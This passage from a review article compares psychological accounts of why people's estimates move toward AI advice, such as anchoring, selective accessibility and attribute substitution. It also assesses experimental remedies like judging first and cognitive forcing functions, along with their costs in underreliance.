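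mean pull = share who adopt + share who compromise × their average pull

If 40% of pathologists keep their own estimate, 20% adopt the AI's and 40% move a third of the way toward it, the mean shift is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3, or 1/3. The mean would be the same if every pathologist moved a third of the way.

A researcher can estimate the shares with a mixture model, which calculates how likely each observed answer is under each strategy and finds the shares that make the whole set of answers most likely. Suppose unaided answers scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and compromises scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. An answer of 79% or 80% almost certainly comes from someone who copied the system. An answer of 65% is only about three and a half times as likely from a compromiser as from someone who ignored the advice. Because one such answer is weak evidence,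 the researcher needs each pathologist to judge many slides. Those judgments would also show whether the same few people copy every time or everyone copies occasionally.

Himmelstein and Budescu applied their model to three datasets, including the experiments by Logg and colleagues with advice labelled as an algorithm's. In all three, the pulls had peaks at 0 and 1 and a third group in between, and people differed substantially in whether they chose one estimate or averaged the two. The model allows only pulls from 0 to 1, so researchers have to clip or drop pulls outside that range. Clipping adds to both peaks and counts someone who moved past the advice as having adopted it.

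Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, avoided most of this problem by keeping values between −5 and 5. They recruited over 1,100 people online for tasks such as identifying the art period of a painting or the city in a photograph. Participants marked their confidence in one of two labels on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and answered again. In the main experiments, they moved the slider noticeably in only 34% to 54.5% of responses, depending on the task and the source of the advice.

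However, each account can produce more than one peak. On the insufficient adjustment account, a pathologist whose plausible range includes 80% keeps it, which looks like copying. Experiments that ask for a first answer can also create a peak at 0, because someone who starts from their own 50% already has a plausible value and no reason to leave it. Rational judges would also form two peaks if some believed the system was excellent and the others thought it was useless. Two peaks therefore rule out the idea that everyone makes the same partial move, but they don't establish attribute substitution.

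Averages can also lead researchers to the wrong model of how people combine evidence. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 78.6% of answers did not change after the AI's recommendation. The recommendation often agreed with what people already believed, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean that they ignored the AI. Kovach and colleagues calculate that between 56% and 85% of answers would stay unchanged under their nearest-belief rule, where people move only if the recommendation conflicts with what they believe.

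They compared that rule with a modified version of Bayes' rule by fitting both to part of the data and predicting the rest. On the pooled data, the Bayesian version predicted worse in all 100 random splits. But when they fitted the models to each person separately and allowed people to draw different implications from a message, the Bayesian version predicted 37.7% of participants better. A mixture model put the share of Bayesian-type participants at 32.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 38%. The pooled result alone would wrongly suggest that nobody updates in a roughly Bayesian way.

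### High advice, low advice and movement away

So far the pathologist's plausible range has been symmetrical. Suppose instead that they would say 50% alone but could accept anything from 40% to 70%, perhaps because a dark area of the slide may or may not be tumour. Someone who adjusts from the advice and stops at the edge of this range answers 70% after advice of 80% (a pull of 0.67) and 40% after advice of 20% (a pull of 0.33). Someone who always adjusts by five steps of 4 points answers 60% and 40%, an equal pull of 0.33 in each direction. The average pull is also equal in both directions if a third of pathologists copy the advice.

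Selective accessibility predicts that high and low advice will pull unequally if the evidence is lopsided. If three quarters of the evidence the pathologist could notice suggests 40% and one quarter suggests 80%, the balanced estimate is 50%. High advice could then raise the estimate by up to 30 points, but low advice could lower it by at most 10. A rational judge would also move further in the direction where their error might be larger, so unequal pulls can't distinguish bias from good judgment.

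Kovach and colleagues found that AI advice pulled people's estimates more strongly toward "over 21" than toward "under 21". When people were at least 90% sure that someone was under 21 and the AI disagreed, their estimate of the chance that the person was over 21 rose from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. When they were at least 90% sure that the person was over 21 and the AI disagreed, that estimate fell only from 97.6% to 77.6%. This is probably because participants thought the AI's "over 21" answers were right more often than its "under 21" answers. In fact, 73% of its "over 21" answers and 80% of its "under 21" answers were right.

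Movement away from the advice, or contrast, is harder for some accounts to explain. In the loop, people stop at the near edge of their plausible range, so they never pass their own best estimate. The equation happens to allow contrast. If the system gives 55% and the pathologist takes five steps of 4 points downwards, the answer is 35%, which is 15 points below their unaided judgment and a pull of −3. Nobody has reported people behaving like this. In the capital cities data, nearby advice got low weight mainly because people kept their first answer. The only large overshoot among the adjustment studies came from the experiment in which people marked distances on a line, and the line itself may have caused it.

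Selective accessibility allows contrast when the advice concerns something that doesn't represent the case being judged. After considering an 80% estimate for another patient's slide, a pathologist may see the current slide as sparse by comparison.

Attribute substitution does not by itself predict contrast, a shift away from the advice, because a person either takes the system's answer or doesn't. Someone who notices the substitution might overcorrect for it, but the correction would then cause the contrast.

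Rational weighting permits contrast, a shift away from the advice, when the system tends to make the same errors as the person but larger ones. If the system's error variance is twice the pathologist's and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the best weight on the advice is about −0.18. The best answer for a pathologist who first estimated 50% and then received advice of 80% is therefore about 45%. The same poor staining has probably pushed both estimates up, the system's further than the pathologist's, so the gap between them shows which way the pathologist has erred.

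Contrast appears to be rare with AI advice. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, 98.1% of responses either stayed the same or moved towards the recommendation. If that figure covers all the answers, about 1.9% moved away, which is roughly one in eleven of the answers that changed. Some of those could be slider errors. On average, each of the 377 participants either moved towards the recommendations or did not move. In the pension experiment, people who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the recommended one in every respect revised it as much as others did, but less of their revision went towards the AI's recommendation, which may be a different kind of resistance.

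### Changing the label

The equation for insufficient adjustment and the simplest form of selective accessibility include the advised number but not its source, so they predict that labeling the same advice "AI" or "human" has no effect. In the rational account, the label matters if it changes how accurate people think the advice is. If people instead substitute a judgment of how competent the source seems for a judgment of the estimate, the label should change how many of them adopt the advice.

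Experiments with labels show that the source often matters, and newer analyses show at which point. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and said it was 80% accurate, but attributed it to a human or an AI. These are the shares of responses in which people moved the slider:

| Task | Advice labelled human | Advice labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Art period | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City | 48.2% | 54.5% |
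| Income from census data | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 39.8% | 34.0% |

Participants thought AI would do better than people at the first three tasks and worse at spotting sarcasm, and they moved more often for the source they expected to be better. Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference in how far participants moved when they did move, but the threshold for significance was strict (p < 0.01), so small differences may remain. In a smaller experiment, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions with advice from a real AI model. They moved in just under 30% of responses under either label. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to move, but experience had no reliable effect on how far they moved.

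Himmelstein and Budescu similarly concluded from Logg and colleagues' data that the algorithm label made people more likely to adopt the advice outright but did not change how they averaged. The difference between the two labels in the photograph experiment, 0.45 against 0.30, could therefore come from 15 more people in every 100 copying the advice instead of ignoring it.

Other recent work finds weaker effects. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the estimated weight was 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, but the confidence intervals for the two AI systems overlap widely. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which people forecast geopolitical events, chose an adviser and then revised their forecasts. They tended to prefer advice that combined humans and algorithms,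 but they revised in the same way whichever source they chose. Because people presumably trusted the source they picked, the experiments could miss differences that appear when researchers assign the source.

These results suggest that beliefs about the source mostly determine whether people use advice at all, which is hard to explain with any account that attributes the pull to the number alone.

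### Withdrawing the advice

Suppose the pathologist learns that the 80% belonged to a different slide, and then answers a related question from memory, such as how closely packed the cells in this slide were. On the selective accessibility account, the pathologist remembers mostly dense areas and says that the cells were closely packed. Someone who adjusted from 80% or copied it doesn't have this distorted memory, so the advice should affect their answer only if they base it on their earlier estimate. A rational judge would disregard the 80% after learning that it came from another slide.

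Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues have results on part of this, with ordinary anchors. Their participants estimated the chance of a recession and immediately afterwards answered related questions. For each point that the anchors added to the recession estimate, people rated national unemployment as 0.54 points more likely to rise. With a gap of 16 points between the high and low anchors, that implies a difference of nearly 9 points on a question for which nobody had seen an anchor. In the donation experiment, the anchors multiplied people's estimates of what other households give by 10, and the amount they said they would give themselves by 1.6. But the recession anchors did not reliably change answers on a simpler scale about national unemployment, or on one about the person's own household finances.

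This carry-over shows that an anchor can change more than the number it was attached to. It doesn't show that selective accessibility is the cause, because someone who has just written down a 60% chance of recession, however they arrived at it, may reason from that figure to higher unemployment. Nobody withdrew the anchors, either. A cleaner experiment would have some people answer the related question without giving the first estimate. Apparently no one has published such a test with AI advice.

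### Whose confidence?

The accounts also make different predictions about how confident people should be. A pathologist who stops adjusting at 60%, the edge of the range that seems plausible, shouldn't be very confident in that figure. One who has found evidence for a high figure should be more confident. One who has copied the system and mistaken its answer for their own should have about as much confidence as the system displays. A rational judge should become more confident when the system agrees, and often less confident when it disagrees widely.

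The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study rated their confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 3.30 alone and 3.64 with the AI. With the AI they were also seeing the slides for a second time, which could itself have raised their confidence. Each extra point of confidence with the AI went with 0.08 more reliance on it. This link is the opposite of what we would expect if uncertain people stopped adjusting at the edge of the range they find plausible, but it fits the other accounts.

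The responses in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study look more rational. People became surer of their first answer when the advice agreed and less sure when it disagreed. More confident advice made them more likely to respond, but had little effect on how far they moved.

It would be more telling if people reported the system's certainty about one question as their own certainty about another. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone, and immediate feedback reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Rational weighting can't easily explain this, because an AI's certainty is not evidence of how well someone does alone. Substitution can explain it, because the system's confidence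 is a different attribute from one's own ability and comes to mind more easily. But people might equally start from the system's confidence rating and adjust too little. The experiment concerns how sure people feel and doesn't show that an AI's estimate for one case changes people's later estimates.

### The predictions compared

| What changes | Insufficient adjustment | Selective accessibility | Attribute substitution | Rational weighting | Result with AI advice |
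|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is more extreme | Same answer (loop) or full pass-through (equation) | Little change once fitting evidence runs out | Copied answers follow the advice | Partial pass-through, less if trust falls | Partial pass-through in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* |
| Spread of answers | One cluster, unless some people accept the advice at once | One cluster | Peaks at the advice and the unaided judgment | One cluster if people trust the system equally | Many answers unmoved, and the rest varied (Vodrahalli and colleagues; Himmelstein and Budescu) |
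| Plausible range is lopsided | More pull on the wider side (loop) | More pull where there is more evidence to find | Equal pull | More pull where one's own error may be larger | Unequal pull, probably because of trust (Kovach and colleagues) |
| Movement away from advice | None (loop), or overshoot (equation) | When the advice seems to describe something else | None | When the system exaggerates shared errors | Rare (Kovach and colleagues) |
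| Source label | No effect | No effect in the simplest form | More or fewer people copy | Depends on beliefs about accuracy | Changed how often people moved, not how far (Vodrahalli and colleagues) |
| Advice withdrawn, related question asked | Effect only through the earlier answer | Effect persists | Effect only through the earlier answer | No effect | No test known |
| Confidence | Low near the edge | Higher | Follows the system's | Higher with agreement | Higher with the AI (Rosbach and colleagues); followed the AI's (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*) |

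Several of these predictions are less firm in practice than they appear. The loop can fit any answer between the advice and the unaided judgment if researchers infer the plausible range from the answer, so they need to ask participants for the range beforehand. The revised version by Röseler and colleagues, in which people can step in both directions, needs a turning rule before it can make any of the predictions in the table. Selective accessibility doesn't predict how far a piece of advice shifts recall, and attribute substitution doesn't predict how many people will copy the advice.

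Rational weighting may constrain predictions the least of all the accounts when nobody knows how accurate the system is. Kovach and colleagues show that if researchers place no limits on what people believe about a system, Bayes' rule can produce any change from one intermediate probability to another. The only real constraint is that someone who gives an event a probability of exactly 0 or 1 should never change their mind. Participants who reported extreme beliefs often changed their answers when the AI contradicted them, although a person who reports 0% may only mean that something is very unlikely.

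Kovach and colleagues also measured how flexible each model is by fitting it to artificial data unrelated to their participants. Their basic nearest-belief rule, which has one adjustable number, fitted the artificial data poorly, as a strict rule should, but captured 91% of the predictable variation in the participants' pooled answers. The modified Bayesian rule has three adjustable numbers and captured 42%. A verbal account of anchoring would benefit from the same test, because fitting the answer of 60% is not evidence for a model that could fit any answer.

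### Accounts that work together

The accounts can be combined. Vodrahalli and colleagues propose that people first decide whether to use the advice and then how to combine it with their own judgment. Himmelstein and Budescu's model has a similar structure. Trust, or a quick impression of the system's competence, could determine who adopts the advice and who ignores it. Adjustment, one-sided recall or rational weighting could then determine how far the others move. One-sided recall could also follow adjustment, as Mussweiler and colleagues suggest for absurd anchors.

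Such a combination could easily become an account that fits everything. A researcher could prevent this by estimating the shares from one piece of advice and predicting the answers to another. Suppose that after advice of 80%, 40% of pathologists keep their 50%, 20% copy the system and 40% answer 60%. If the shares stay the same when the advice is 95%, the group's mean depends on what the compromisers do:

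| How the compromisers reach their answer | Their answer to 95% | Mean of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the plausible edge, or the same recall shift | 60% | 63% |
| Rational weight of 1/3 | 65% | 65% |
| Five fixed steps | 75% | 69% |

The means are only 6 points apart, so a small change in the number of people who copy could hide the difference. The compromisers' own answers are 15 points apart. A researcher could first identify the compromisers from their answers to other slides, then test the adjustment and recall accounts on the people those accounts apply to.

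## What each account says would reduce the pull, and what trials found

If the pathologist's answer of 60% is a mistake, the best way to prevent it depends on how the pathologist reached it. On the insufficient adjustment account, they started at the system's 80% and stopped too soon. More time, a reward for accuracy or a clear idea of which way to move should bring them closer to their own 50%. On the selective accessibility account, they have too many dense areas of the slide in mind and need to think of the sparse ones. Time alone shouldn't help, because if three quarters of the features they notice suggest a high figure, noticing more in the same proportion will still lead them to 60%. On the attribute substitution account, they have answered a different question, so it should help to repeat the original one or get their answer before the system's figure appears.

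The remedies for insufficient adjustment have had mixed results. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study disagreed more with wrong AI advice when they had more time, but extra time made no difference with ordinary anchors. Knowing which direction to adjust weakened the effect of ordinary anchors, while forewarning had no effect in the replications. Payment made people consult an AI slightly less often, but they still gave many of its wrong answers.

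### Considering the opposite

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the remedy for selective accessibility on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to their workplaces and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some of them that he thought the car should sell for 5,000 German marks, and the others 2,800, then asked whether that was too high or too low. He told half of the experts that a friend thought 5,000 was too high, or 2,800 too low, and asked them for arguments against the figure. Every expert then estimated the car's value.

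| | Estimate after 5,000 | Estimate after 2,800 | Gap | Gap as a share of the 2,200 marks between the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Reasons against the figure | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 | 0.16 |

Giving reasons against the anchor price removed about two thirds of the anchoring effect, even among experts with the car in front of them. Those who listed more reasons against 5,000 marks also tended to give lower estimates, though this correlation (−0.39) was not quite statistically significant. For 2,800 marks, the correlation was −0.23, which was also not significant and in the wrong direction, since more reasons why a price is too low should raise the estimate. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer suggest that 2,800 marks seemed reasonable to the experts, who found only 1.3 reasons against it on average, compared with 2.7 against 5,000.

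Selective accessibility can explain the smaller gap, because experts who looked for reasons against the figure had more balanced evidence in mind. But the experimenter also told those experts whether a friend thought the figure was too high or too low. In later experiments by Simmons and colleagues, knowing which way to adjust weakened anchoring even when nobody listed reasons. An expert who adjusts from 5,000 marks would therefore also have moved further after hearing that the figure was too high. The experts had just judged the direction themselves, so the friend's opinion may only have confirmed it, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A trial with four groups could separate them if one group heard only the direction, one only listed reasons, one did both and one did neither.

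A remedy can work even if the account that suggested it is wrong. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two more ways considering the opposite might help. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or feel less certain and choose a middle value. A pathologist who splits the difference between the system's 80% and an opposite figure of 20% arrives at 50% without recalling anything about the slide.

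The mechanics might also have been too polite to contradict a customer until he invited them to. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer therefore ran a second study, in which 31 students considered numbers that they believed came from something like a wheel of fortune. The students judged whether Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next German election was above or below 20% or 80%, and then estimated it. They also answered a similar question about the opposition leader. Before estimating, some listed three arguments for the event, some listed three against it and the rest listed none. These are the average estimates, in standard deviations above or below the mean:

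| Anchor | No arguments | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.37 | +0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.12 | −0.67 |

Nobody told the students that a number was too high or too low, so knowing which way to adjust can't explain why the arguments moved their estimates. This supports the second stage of selective accessibility, in which people base their estimates on whatever is in their minds.

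The results fit the first stage less well. If considering 80% had already brought to mind reasons why Kohl might win, listing such reasons should have added little. But it raised estimates by 0.52 after the 80% anchor, about as much as after the 20% anchor (0.51). Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer think the students came up with further reasons when asked, which is possible, but each figure is based on only 10 or 11 answers, too few to settle the question.

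The arguments seem to have offset the anchor's influence rather than removing it, and they can overcorrect. Students who argued against a high number ended up below the average, and lower than those who argued against a low number.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort a judgment that was accurate before. This is a risk with AI advice, which is often right. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 70%, and the system's estimate of 80% has drawn the pathologist from 50% to 60%. Listing reasons why 80% is too high could bring the pathologist back to 50%, further from the truth.

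Considering the opposite may also have a smaller effect than it did with the mechanics. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who considered the opposite of a high anchor rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 on average, compared with 6.21 among those who didn't. They also put their chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74%. Both differences are significant only in a one-sided test, and ratings of the supplier's service did not reliably differ.

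### Judging before seeing the advice

All three accounts give some reason to ask for the pathologist's own judgment before showing the system's figure. Under attribute substitution, a pathologist who has already answered the hard question can't easily replace that answer with the system's figure. Under selective accessibility, the 80% can't affect what they look for on a slide they have already examined. Under insufficient adjustment, they will start from their own 50% instead of the system's 80%.

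*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with written recommendations. The study randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups and analysed the answers of 218. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered in class but took notes and finished tasks. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as low engagement and emphasised calling on students at random.

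One group of trainees answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise. A second group saw the recommendation first, answered, and could revise after a prompt to reread the scenario. The third group worked without AI. Each trainee with AI saw six recommendations that matched an expert panel's answers and six misleading ones.

| | Plan and rationale both correct, good advice | Plan and rationale both correct, misleading advice | Copied misleading advice completely |
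|---|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 65.2% | 53.5% | 25.8% |
| Saw the advice first | 66.2% | 37.3% | 46.8% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it first did worse than the group without AI, while those who judged before seeing it did about as well as that group. The prompt to reread the scenario resembles the other remedy for attribute substitution, reminding people of the question. Trainees who received the prompt still copied almost half of the misleading recommendations. It may have helped somewhat, but its effect can't be isolated because no group saw the advice first without it.

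The trainees still changed their answers after judging first. They corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of the cases with good advice and abandoned a right one in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice. The trial supports the remedy, though Yan didn't preregister it. It doesn't favour any of the three accounts, because Yan didn't measure what the trainees noticed or remembered.

The disadvantage of judging first is that the pathologist's own estimate may become the anchor. Suppose the pathologist's estimate is 50% and the system's is 80%, the system's error variance is a quarter of the pathologist's, and their errors are unrelated. The advice should then get a weight of 0.8, which makes the best answer 74%. A pathologist who would accept anything from 40% to 60% may stay at 50%.

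Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, looked for this in two experiments with 257 business students in South Korea. Each student rated the creditworthiness of 30 companies on a scale from 1 (best) to 20, in three sessions over about two months. After each rating, the students saw an AI system's rating and could accept the advice and change their own. The 135 students in the second experiment also saw each company's rating from the previous year. The AI had the same information about the companies as the students but was more accurate.

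Students accepted the advice in only 2,520 of 7,710 cases, or about a third. Each extra grade between a student's first rating and the AI's raised the chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 in the second. But when students did accept the advice, they tended to close a smaller share of larger gaps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the first rating remained a strong anchor even for students who had decided to change it.

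That second effect is small. In the first experiment, each extra grade lowered the share of the distance covered by 0.002, so a gap of ten grades instead of five would lower it by 0.01. In the second experiment, the same change would lower it by 0.07. The grading scale could also explain part of the effect. If students could give only whole grades, anyone one grade away from the advice who moved towards it had to adopt it fully, while someone five grades away could stop partway.

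The many cases in which students didn't change their rating are stronger evidence that they used the advice too little. In Lee and colleagues' regressions, final ratings that moved all the way to the advice were closer to the official rating than those that didn't move, by about 3.2 grades in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second. Students may have kept their first rating because it anchored them, but they may also have distrusted the AI or preferred an answer whose reasons they knew. Lee and colleagues didn't measure what the students were thinking.

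The two ratings were also not always independent. Without the previous year's rating, the students' first ratings and the AI's moved closer together with practice. This could mean that students were learning from the AI, but for about half of them, the AI also used their own first ratings to make its recommendations.

### Waiting for the advice or asking for it

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general rule about when to follow the AI and rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation. People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. This is close to attribute substitution, because judging whether the system is competent is easier than judging whether its recommendation is right.

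To interrupt this habit, Buçinca and colleagues borrowed an idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors stop and think. They call such interventions cognitive forcing functions, and tried three:

- **Judging first.** People answered, then saw the advice and could revise. Buçinca and colleagues expected them to wonder why the AI disagreed.
- **Waiting.** For 30 seconds, people saw a message that the AI was processing the image. They were supposed to form a hypothesis in the meantime and check the AI's explanation against it.
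- **Asking.** People saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Someone who has requested an explanation should pay more attention to it, and unrequested advice can provoke resistance.

In the experiment, 199 online workers had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. The designs included some without AI and some that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Each person worked with two of the designs.

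| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people were still much better at spotting the ingredient without its help. Overall accuracy did not reliably improve. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show which one to choose.

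The success of these measures doesn't favour one account over the others either. A thirty-second wait before the advice appears gives people no extra time to adjust away from it. The wait should help against insufficient adjustment only if people use it to form their own estimate, which amounts to judging first without recording the answer. A button that reveals the advice reduces the average pull on any account, because people who never press it never see the advice.

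More recent experiments suggest that asking for advice doesn't make people examine it. When Shaw and Nave's participants asked an AI for advice and it gave a wrong answer, they usually repeated that answer. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants rarely declined to answer, whether or not they had to request the AI's advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. It comes from correlations between people's ratings and how well they did when the AI was wrong, and people who caught the AI's mistakes may have come to like it less because of them. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the forcing designs at 3.62, compared with 3.78 for the simpler ones, and their trust at 3.72, compared with 3.91. Neither difference was significant, though people did find the forcing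 designs more complex.

People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, the share of meals on which they made both choices correctly rose from 2% with the simpler designs to 11% with the forcing designs. Among the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both halves got much better at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the difference between them depends on the measure. Those who enjoyed thinking were also the ones who liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones.

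### Correcting the AI's answers

Another way to return people's attention to the original question is to have them work out the right answer when they think the AI's is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. Half of the workers also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

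Workers who had to enter a figure missed more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer of its correct answers. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, although the advantage disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

If the workers had lost sight of the question, having to answer it should have helped them notice errors. But they had to answer it only after deciding that the AI was wrong. The requirement made disagreeing more work than agreeing, so the result fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Asking every worker for a figure before showing the AI's would have made the effort equal.

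A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no reliable difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been trying hard, or that the £0.75 bonus was too small. Workers also caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits but 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the task's rules, and more effort may not help someone who hasn't understood those rules.

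Rational weighting would suggest letting people learn how accurate the system is, and the experiment also bears on this remedy. The AI's first three answers were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the other half. This made no reliable difference to how workers treated the remaining seven answers. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less.

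### Less reliance or better reliance

Like extra time, other remedies can weaken the pull of advice without improving decisions, because they can also lead people to reject correct advice more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues call rejecting correct advice underreliance, and note that the forcing designs reduced reliance on the AI when it was right.

The size of that loss follows from the accuracy figures. People who saw the advice at once found the right ingredient on 8% of the meals where the AI was wrong and on 56% of all meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so on the rest they must have found it on about

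(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72%

The same calculation gives (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or 67%, for the forcing designs. They gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If people would respond in the same way to a better or worse AI, the remedy's value depends on how often the AI errs:

| Share of cases where the AI is wrong | Accuracy, advice shown at once | Accuracy, forcing designs |
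|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| 25% | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 46.4% | 51.0% |

The two approaches lead to equally good decisions when the AI is wrong in about 21% of cases. With a more accurate AI, the remedy would still reduce overreliance but make decisions worse on average.

Judging first looks better in Yan's trial, where it gained 16 points with misleading advice and lost only one with good advice. On those figures, it would improve accuracy overall if more than about 6% of the recommendations were misleading. But the loss may be larger. After adjusting for trainees' performance on earlier questions without AI, Yan found that those who judged first had 0.82 times the odds of a correct answer with good advice (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). That would mean a loss of about 4.5 points and a break-even point of about 22%, close to the figure for the forcing designs.

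These calculations treat every error as equally harmful. If missing the AI's mistake could give a patient the wrong treatment, while overruling correct advice only leads to a second test, a remedy that helps people catch more mistakes may be worth using even if it lowers overall accuracy. The requirement to enter a correct figure made workers miss more errors and leave more right answers alone, so it would suit a system that is rarely wrong on tasks where its errors do little harm.

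Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That requires predicting those cases. The AI's own uncertainty is one possible signal, but relying on it would miss the errors the AI makes confidently. An explanation that is easy to check doesn't depend on this prediction, because it can help people accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones.

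The credit raters lost accuracy by staying too close to their own first ratings, so a list of reasons against the AI's rating would probably have kept them there. When an AI is more accurate than employees, Lee and colleagues recommend telling them that following it more closely may improve their decisions.
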